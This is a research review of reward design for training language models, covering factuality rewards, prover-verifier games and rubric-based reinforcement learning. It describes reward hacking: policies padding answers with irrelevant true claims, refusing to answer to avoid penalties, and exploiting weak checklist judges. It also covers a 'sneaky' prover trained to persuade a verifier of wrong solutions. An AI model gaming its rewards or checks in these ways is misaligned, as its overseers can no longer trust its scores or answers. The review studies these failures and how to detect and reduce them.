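A model can raise its precision without becoming more useful. An answer with one safe fact can score as well as an answer with fifty true ones, and off-topic facts count as much as relevant ones. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

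The researchers therefore combined three rewards:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. This also lowers the score of very short answers, since one true claim scores 0.5 and nine score 0.9. The second term rewards detail, with each extra fact adding less than the one before. The third term adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

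The weights determine how much added detail raises the reward. Going from 23 supported claims to 46 adds only 0.007 at $\lambda = 0.01$, but 0.067 at $\lambda = 0.1$. Winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate its own most precise answers to 3,000 questions. They then ran Dr. GRPO on 4,000 more questions, with four answers per question. For evaluation, they used the original VeriScore, which runs on different models from the faster version they built for training. They also used GPT-4o as the judge, instead of the Llama model that gave the relevance reward. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

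| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

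Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the win rate fell to 43.5%. The number of supported claims rose, so the answers had not become less detailed. The researchers think the win rate probably fell because some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

Adding the detail reward raised both detail and precision, because the model included more general statements that were true but irrelevant. The win rate dropped to 36.9%.

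When the reward included both precision and relevance, precision was 23.1 points higher than before training, answers contained 23% more supported claims, and the win rate was 54.4%. Compared with rewarding precision alone, precision was only 1.6 points lower and the win rate was 10.9 points higher. Most of the lost quality therefore came from leaving relevance out of the reward.

### Where more detail begins to cost quality

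The last three rows come close to a weight sweep that can locate a trade-off. The weights on precision and relevance stay fixed while the weight on detail rises from 0 to 0.01 to 0.1. Precision hardly changes, but supported claims rise from 29.0 to 44.2 and the win rate falls from 54.4% to 45.7%. With the detail weight at 0.1, answers contain 88% more supported claims than the original model's, but the judge prefers the original model's answers.

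Each extra supported claim lowers the win rate by 0.5 to 0.7 points. If the win rate falls evenly between the last two settings, it reaches 50% at about 36 supported claims, roughly 50% more than the original model wrote. Up to that point, training improves precision and detail, and the judge still usually prefers the new answers to the original ones, but with more detail than that, it usually prefers the originals.

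Three settings are too few to establish a frontier, and a better training method might shift the whole curve. The table also lacks a model trained on relevance alone, so, as with DAD, the claim-splitting system, we can't tell whether the verifier reward lowers quality. Such a model might have won far more than 54.4% of comparisons.

The training method seems to matter. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision. It reached 67.8% precision, 25.7 supported claims and a 37.8% win rate, all worse than GRPO with the precision reward alone. The two training targets differed slightly, because the DPO pairs also had to be similar in length.

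The win rate varied across question sets. With precision and relevance, it was 65.2% on LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, but 47.1% on the hard part of Factory, a set of difficult questions checked by people. No people rated the answers, because checking long answers by hand is expensive.

### A checklist made of facts

A reward that counts supported claims gives credit for any true statement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded particular facts instead. Before training, they had the original model answer each question eight times. They checked the claims in those answers against Wikipedia, kept the supported ones, and removed duplicates and unimportant items. The remaining facts became the checklist for that question.

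Their method, KLCF, combines three main rewards. The recall reward is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. The precision reward is the same share, but counts only the checklist facts that the answer addresses. For the third reward, a small truthfulness model, trained on claims that had already been checked, scores all the claims in the answer without search. The weights on these three rewards add up to 1, and smaller terms cover general quality, length and format.

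The researchers varied the weights for Qwen2.5-14B, starting from the base model without instruction tuning. LongWiki tests long answers about subjects in Wikipedia. All results are percentages.

| Weights: recall, precision, truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.1 | 43.5 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8 | 42.4 | 81.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 69.5 | 49.0 | 79.3 |
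| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 69.2 | 51.2 | 70.3 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 65.5 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 43.4 | 67.9 | 22.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 15.3 |

On LongWiki, raising the weight on truthfulness from zero to one third improved both precision and recall, although Li and colleagues write that a higher weight always improves precision and consistently lowers recall. Raising it from one third to one half increased precision by 6.2 points and lowered recall by only 1.4. Recall collapsed only when the weight on recall reached zero.

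The win rate fell earlier on Factory than on LongFact. On Factory, it dropped from 81.5% to 65.5% while the model still earned a reward for recall. On LongFact, it stayed between 94.6% and 96.4% in those settings and fell to 49.2% and 36.8% without the recall reward. How soon truthfulness starts to reduce helpfulness therefore depends on the questions.

These win rates are against an untuned base model, which is easy to beat. KLCF also improved Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a stronger starting point. On LongFact, recall rose from 41.2% to 68.6% and precision from 78.8% to 80.8%, with a win rate of 97.6%. In the researchers' example, the answer is much longer after training, so part of that win rate may come from the judge favoring longer answers.

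A simpler reward achieved much of the same gain. The researchers also trained a version of the 14-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. When they rewarded only precision, measured by FActScore, its win rate on LongFact was 29.6%. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised that to 70.3%, and KLCF reached 79.3%. Some reward for coverage seems to be essential, and the checklist adds a smaller improvement.

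The checklist can't reward a fact that appeared in none of the original model's eight attempts. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want training to bring out knowledge already in the model rather than add new facts.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a verifier that checked the whole answer against retrieved web passages. The reward was 0 if the verifier found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

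The binary reward removes the benefit of padding. Suppose an answer contains eight true claims and two false ones. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises its precision from 80% to 90%, but the binary reward stays at 0. However, the binary reward also gives the model a stronger reason to say less. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims has a 21% chance of being free of errors, compared with 60% for ten claims and 77% for five.

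In the main experiment, most of the claims Qwen3-8B cut were false. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The next table compares this reward with one based on VeriScore's continuous score. The error rate is the share of false claims in long answers.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Error rate (%) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
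| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 53.9 | 17.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors slightly more than the VeriScore reward and preserved nearly all of the measured quality. However, the VeriScore reward in this comparison apparently had no relevance term, so it resembles the precision-only reward that also lowered the win rate in the Llama experiments. The binary reward might have no advantage over a VeriScore reward that included relevance.

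The stopping rule also makes the comparison less clear. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their quality benchmarks, so the scores that show preserved quality were also used in choosing the model. The VeriScore model still ended 23% lower on AlpacaEval, so the rule evidently didn't limit both runs in the same way.

The penalty for drifting from the original model also helps preserve quality. In one test with a weak penalty, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers that contained few errors, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Tripling the penalty prevented this. Making the reward binary was not enough by itself, because quality still dropped when the researchers rewarded every answer with a VeriScore above 0.5.

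On short questions, the trained model learned to say "I don't know", which the reward treats as free of errors. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, the model's accuracy barely changed, so it still had the knowledge.

### When fewer claims means less information

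Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar reward without a penalty for drift. An answer received a reward of 1 only if every claim was supported, and they subtracted up to 0.2 for low information density. Adding detail therefore raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of an error-free answer by less than 20 percentage points.

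The table shows results before and after training for the version in which the model also summarises its reasoning. The last column is the product of the other two. FactScore here refers to the biography questions used for the metric of the same name.

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Share correct (%) | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9 → 97.3 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
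| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7 → 91.2 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, FactScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7 → 75.7 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| MiMo-7B, FactScore | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1 → 27.2 | 3.8 → 3.1 |

On LongFact, where most claims were already correct, answers lost between a quarter and a third of their correct claims. On the biographies, most of the removed claims were false, and Qwen3-4B's answers even gained correct ones. The loss of information therefore depends on how reliable the model was before training, and averaging over easy and hard questions can hide this loss.

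Refusals also improve the reported accuracy, because the accuracy score for whole answers counts a refusal as correct. Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the biography questions after training.

Wang and colleagues describe a "fundamental trade-off" between detail and accuracy. The Llama experiments don't support that as a general rule, because precision and the number of supported claims rose together. With an all-or-nothing reward, each added claim risks losing all of it, so much of the loss of detail may come from the reward. But a model whose claims are already 90% correct has less room to improve both.

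Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retested both rewards in *Only Say What You Know*. They used a score that combines precision with the number of correct claims, capped at an expected number for each subject, so omitting true facts lowers the score.

| Model | No training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Separating reasoning from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
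| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Neither reward clearly improved the two smaller Qwen models, which suggests that they gained precision mainly by giving up correct detail. Llama-3.1-8B gained more than six points with either reward. The binary reward was no better overall than the VeriScore reward, although the score doesn't measure relevance, which the binary reward was supposed to improve.

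The last column shows the researchers' own method. The model explores freely in its reasoning, labels each step as reliable or unreliable, and bases its answer on the reliable steps. This method scored highest for all four models, so the other methods had not reached the frontier. GPT-5 wrote the training answers by revising the model's original answers using the labels, so the gain may not come only from separating reliable steps from unreliable ones.

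### The accuracy cost of checkable solutions

Similarly, a written solution to a math problem has to lead the model to the answer and convince a reader that the answer is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school problems with a reward for correct answers alone. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

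The remedy at OpenAI was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that it finds convincing.

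Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every incorrect solution from the sneaky one. The sneaky prover's solutions become training examples for the next verifier, so tricks that worked once become less effective. The researchers hoped that solutions a small model can check would also be easier for people to check.

In the human tests, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But training for correctness alone produced even higher accuracy, and the OpenAI researchers call this difference a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the game and 80% for correctness alone.

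Part of the loss may come from the reward. For each problem, the researchers subtracted the average verifier score from every solution's score. The helpful prover then earned rewards such as these:

| Solution | Verifier score relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Incorrect | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −0.5 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier scores as unconvincing gets a lower reward than an incorrect one that it scores as fairly convincing. The researchers put persuasiveness first because this made training work better. They tried a reward that always puts correctness first, but it trained the verifier less reliably, and they didn't test the resulting solutions with people.

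The two roles share one model, so they may also interfere with each other. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the sneaky role was learning to give wrong answers.

Kirchner and colleagues also say they may have overestimated the trade-off. The prover had to work out the answer in the same text it wrote for the verifier, so that text served two purposes, like the hotel's 60-word message. They suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its working into a readable solution.

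### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat, the solver, only to give correct answers. They then froze it and trained a second copy, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The translator lost reward if its final answer differed from the solver's. They also gave a sneaky translator the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer and argue for a wrong one.

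On 1,024 grade-school problems, the results were:

| System | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |

The combined system lost almost no accuracy, and the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The translator's prompt partly explains this result, because it includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The experiment shows that a model can reliably copy an answer while training on another goal. Whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check is a harder question.

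The evidence on that question is thin. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, so the verifier had become harder to fool. The researchers also saw solutions become shorter and better structured over the rounds, but they didn't test whether people could check them.

One of their examples suggests that brevity can go too far. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before its training, the translator calculated 126 for today, added 42 and gave 168. After eight rounds, it calculated 126 and then stated "Answer: 168" without showing the addition, which is the step a reader most needs to check. The sneaky translator's wrong solution has the same steps but ends with 126, so it looks more consistent than the correct one.

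The 35-point lead over the ordinary game doesn't measure how much the two goals conflict, because the ordinary prover also had no separate space to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. A single model with private reasoning might close much of the gap without a translator.

So the decoupled design avoids the loss of accuracy in this experiment, but the system has to write two solutions for every problem, and the developers have to train the translator and its verifier over several rounds. The design also creates a new risk that the translator will omit a necessary step or give an argument the solver never used, because the reward checks only that the final answers match. A valid new argument would still help the reader, who can check an answer without knowing how the solver found it.

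The translator's treatment of wrong answers matters more, since the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. A good rewrite would make the mistake easier to find, but the reward doesn't consistently encourage this. When the solver is wrong, a rewrite with an above-average verifier score loses reward in proportion to that score, while one with a below-average score loses a fixed 2 points, which is always more. Training can therefore favour wrong solutions that look slightly more convincing than usual. Researchers could test whether this makes errors harder to spot by repeating the 45-second test with the solver's original solutions and the translator's rewrites, including the wrong ones.

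## Can a model satisfy the checklist and still write worse answers?

Developers often add a checklist to keep a policy from exploiting its verifier, but the policy can exploit the checklist too. The judge may credit an answer for an item it doesn't meet. Or the judge may apply every item correctly while the checklist leaves out something readers need, as DAD's checklist leaves out coverage. A more accurate judge helps only with the first problem.

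### Credit that the answer didn't earn

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own checklist from the RubricHub collection. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) supplying the reward and another with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping everything else the same.

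A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in training, then applied the same checklists to the same answers. The percentages below compare the two training judges with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained policy, as shares of all judgments.

| Training judge | Agreed, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreed, science | Wrongly credited, science |
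|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Strong | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |

The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, its members had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81, compared with 80 for the strong judge and 75 to 76 for the weak one. Judged against the experts' marks, the strong judge was about as good as the panel, and the weak judge was closer to it than the table suggests.

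To follow the problem through training, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they look at the items that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint, and compute the share that all three panel members reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over all items of all test prompts.

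Suppose the judge newly credits one of the hotel's notes for naming the stop (weight 1.0), giving the fare (0.7) and sounding friendly (0.3). The note says only that "the fare is low", so all three panel members reject the credit for the fare. One of them also rejects the credit for the stop, but that rejection doesn't count because the other two accept the credit. The exploitation rate is 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%.

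Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, didn't solve the problem. Under the weak judge, their rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

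The rate can rise without the policy getting worse. Fewer real improvements remain late in training, so errors can make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. The panel's scores are easier to interpret. In the weak medical run, the panel's average score went from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250 and 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The policy ended better than it started, but the last 200 steps brought no improvement and perhaps a slight decline.

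The results are similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians. On 1,000 of these conversations, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing 19% of its gain (the study's text gives this figure as 25%). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

### Three kinds of judging error

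Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each judgment had failed, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here use the hotel's notes.

| Error | Share | Item | What the note contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound item is enough | 36.0% | Names the stop and the side of the road | Only the stop |
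| The judge infers what the note doesn't state | 34.6% | States that guests can pay by card | "Paying is easy" |
| The judge accepts something merely related | 29.4% | Gives the fare from the station | A remark about fares in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed during training.

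Better wording should prevent some of these errors. In a third of all cases, an item required two things and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. Splitting such items in two would prevent this error, though the judge could still misread either half or infer that it was met.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every item at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a warning signal that needs no judge. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers per question, and compute how likely the policy finds each answer with and without the checklist in view:

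$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per token, $x$ the question, $C$ the checklist and $y$ the answer. An answer that averages −0.8 with the checklist and −1.2 without it contributes −0.4. As $\Delta$ rises towards zero, the policy is learning to write without the checklist what it would write with the checklist in its prompt.

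Those answers are a good target. When the untrained policy could see the medical checklist, the panel scored its answers 0.75, about twice the best score from training with the weak judge when the policy couldn't see the checklist.

In all four runs, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the signal stalled or reversed while the training reward was still rising. Stopping at the signal's peak had only a small practical benefit. Across three policy sizes, it lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak.

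The signal also can't detect anything missing from the checklist, because it measures how close the policy has come to answers written with access to that checklist.

### When the checklist omits what matters

For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final model from the strong medical run, using the three panel models in two ways. Once they judged the answers with the checklist, and once without it. On 432 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie. With the checklist, the majority of the panel preferred the trained model on 373 of them (86%). Without it, the majority preferred the untrained model on 355 (82%). (The text of the study gives 85.8% and 78.4%, which these counts don't reproduce.)

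The judges without the checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

One possible reason is that the checklists mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the items about inclusion to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the items about avoidance to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers,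 from 25.6% to 60.4%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. This resembles the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete rewards, although nobody has shown that its assumptions hold here.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. When a later checkpoint's answer to a question satisfied more of the "contains something" items, it also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to include more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong showed no such correlation (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from writing more rather than from writing less carefully. But any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. A proper test would require changing the balance of the checklist and retraining, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave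 to future work. They also trained each configuration only once.

No people rated the answers, and the instructions to the judges may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained model. The judges were instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it directly penalizes what the policy had learned to do.

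The contrast was much weaker on HealthBench prompts. The overall rating fell by 0.24, and judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. After training, answers to these prompts were 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the main test set.

A stronger judge reduced the loss in quality but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

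### When partial credit rewards incomplete answers

A checklist can also mislead training through partial credit. Dash and colleagues call the difference between the checklist score and the strict pass-or-fail score the relaxation gap. The gap is zero for an answer that meets every item and 0.75 for one that meets three of four. They ask whether training on the average of the item judgments is closer to training on the strict score than training on a single verdict for the whole answer is.

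The result depends on how often the judge is right. Dash and colleagues measured the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B as a judge on instructions that a program can check. When judging single items, it accepted 86.0% of the items that the answer met and rejected 71.2% of the items that the answer didn't meet. When judging whole answers, it accepted only 55.2% of the correct ones and rejected 70.9% of the incorrect ones.

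The next table gives the average squared distance between each reward and the strict score for a four-item checklist at those rates. The error in the policy update is proportional to this distance. The calculation assumes that errors on different items are independent and that, when the judge grades an answer as a whole, it is equally likely to reject any failing answer.

| Items met | Strict score | Error with checklist | Error with one verdict |
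|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The checklist is much better at identifying complete answers and somewhat better at identifying very poor ones, but worse with near misses. An answer that meets three items scores 0.72 on average, not far below the 0.86 for a complete one. Training still favours a complete answer if the policy writes one, but if no answer in the group is complete, it reinforces the near misses.

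Whether this is harmful depends on what the answer leaves out. Partial credit is reasonable for a hotel note that omits the fare, but not for one that omits the stop. A longer checklist doesn't remove this bias.

Partial credit helped considerably in Dash and colleagues' main experiment. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on instructions with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on IFEval rose from 73.9% to 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and to 88.9% when exact programs supplied the reward.

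They also varied the judge and the checklist separately. The table shows IFEval accuracy after 200 training steps.

| Source of the checklist | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Exact programs reached 87.2% accuracy at this point, 3.2 points more than DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the larger judge. Replacing those checklists with the true constraints recovered 2.6 of those points, and also replacing the judge with exact programs recovered the other 0.6. So once the judge was reasonably good, improving the checklist mattered more. But the judge still had to be good enough, since accuracy stayed at 73.8% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and the untrained policy as a fixed judge.

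When the policy and the judge were the same model, training made the judge approve nearly everything. Dash and colleagues prevented this by also training the model on labelled judgments and penalising it for approving answers that had failed the checklist. Accuracy then rose modestly, to 77.0% after 100 steps, and the method needs no separate judge. IFEval measures only whether answers meet constraints, so none of these figures show whether the answers were otherwise good.

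### Making judging errors harder to exploit

A fixed checklist rewards the same things throughout training. If opening every answer with a tidy summary reliably earns credit for good organisation, training reinforces that habit at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) weakens this reinforcement by removing a random share of the items from each checklist at each step and computing the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same reduced checklist, because GRPO compares them with one another.

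They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much per token, graded answers on two outside benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table shows the average scores Claude gave over steps 400 to 600, in per cent, and the best score the run without dropout reached at any point.

| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Best point without dropout |
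|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slowed the late decline but didn't stop it. In the 8B science runs, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. Stopping training at the peak would have done better than dropout in every row, but finding the peak requires the expensive judge or a good warning signal.

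Results also vary a lot between repeated runs. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran the 50% setting twice for the 4B model in medicine and got 26.2 and 23.1. The second score is no better than the score without dropout. Nearly all the other figures come from single runs, so the large science gains at 8B are more convincing than the small medical ones.

A variant called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and removes them together. If two items express the same demand and each has a 50% chance of removal, ordinary dropout removes both only a quarter of the time, while Block Dropout removes both half the time. Its gains over ordinary dropout, each from a single comparison, ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain came from one pair of 4B medical runs, and in the other pair ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

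Neither version needs extra judge calls during training, and similar items have to be grouped only once. But dropout can't add an item that the checklist lacks, and an answer padded to satisfy the whole checklist also satisfies any part of it. Dropping too many items can also lower scores. With 60% dropped, the 8B model's medical score was 0.5 points lower than without dropout.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, target the judging step. They first tested how much a judge's credit depends on the content it is supposed to reward. They took 1,000 answers that the judge had credited with meeting a checklist item and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the item, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on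 the region. The checklist requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it full credit.

MetaRubric asks the judge for three scores per checklist item: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The item earns the lowest of the three. If the judge gives the answer about check-ups 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for content, the item earns 0. MetaRubric also creates a second version of each training prompt by changing one fact, tests whether a small model can recover key facts from the answer, and revises the checklist's wording and weights during training.

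MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed checklist by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. But other GRPO variants achieved most of this gain without MetaRubric's changes to the checklist, and the best of them trailed MetaRubric by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Removing MetaRubric's evidence checks lowered its score by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.6 on a benchmark of dental X-rays. Freezing the checklist's wording and weights lowered those scores by 3.2 and 4.4 points.

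The final revised checklist did not help when Fan and Yoon used it to train a new 4B model, which scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO and 13.0 for MetaRubric. They suggest that revisions help because they match the errors the policy is making at the time. Reusing the method therefore takes a lot of work, since each new policy needs its own revisions and accompanying checks. Each configuration was run only once.

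### Finding defects that the checklist misses

A trained critic can look for new requirements, which dropout and stricter scoring don't do. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a second language model that reads each answer and proposes one likely error. An external validator then checks the proposal. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Both models keep training, so the critic can adapt when the policy's weaknesses change.

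This works because an answer meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. Suppose a biography contains ten claims and one is false. A reward equal to the share of correct claims would be 0.9. If a critic instead picks one claim to check, a perfect critic would always pick the false one, and the reward would be 0. A critic that picked at random would find it one time in ten, and the average reward would again be 0.9. A more skilled critic therefore makes the reward stricter.

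In the main test, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies of 50 people. The share of correct facts was 65.3% before training, 86.7% after training with a method that checked every fact, and 88.9% after training with RLAC, which needed 76,800 checks instead of 438,949. RLAC's answers contained slightly fewer correct facts than those of the exhaustive method (24.3 against 25.1) and fewer wrong ones (3.0 against 3.8). The same automatic fact-checker was used in training and evaluation, so the result could partly reflect the model exploiting that checker.

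RLAC needs fewer checks but adds a second model to train. It can cover requirements that nobody wrote down if the critic identifies them and the validator can test them. Validators can test facts and program behaviour, and Wu and colleagues tried RLAC on both. The padding and loss of relevance in the Scale AI experiment would be harder to catch because no reliable validator exists for them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats two steps for up to seven rounds:

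1. A language model writes an answer that passes every item on the checklist but has a serious defect, which a separate judge must confirm.
2. Another model revises the checklist so that this answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the other valid items survive.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first checklist covered only the capital, so the answer got full marks, but the revised checklist catches the error.

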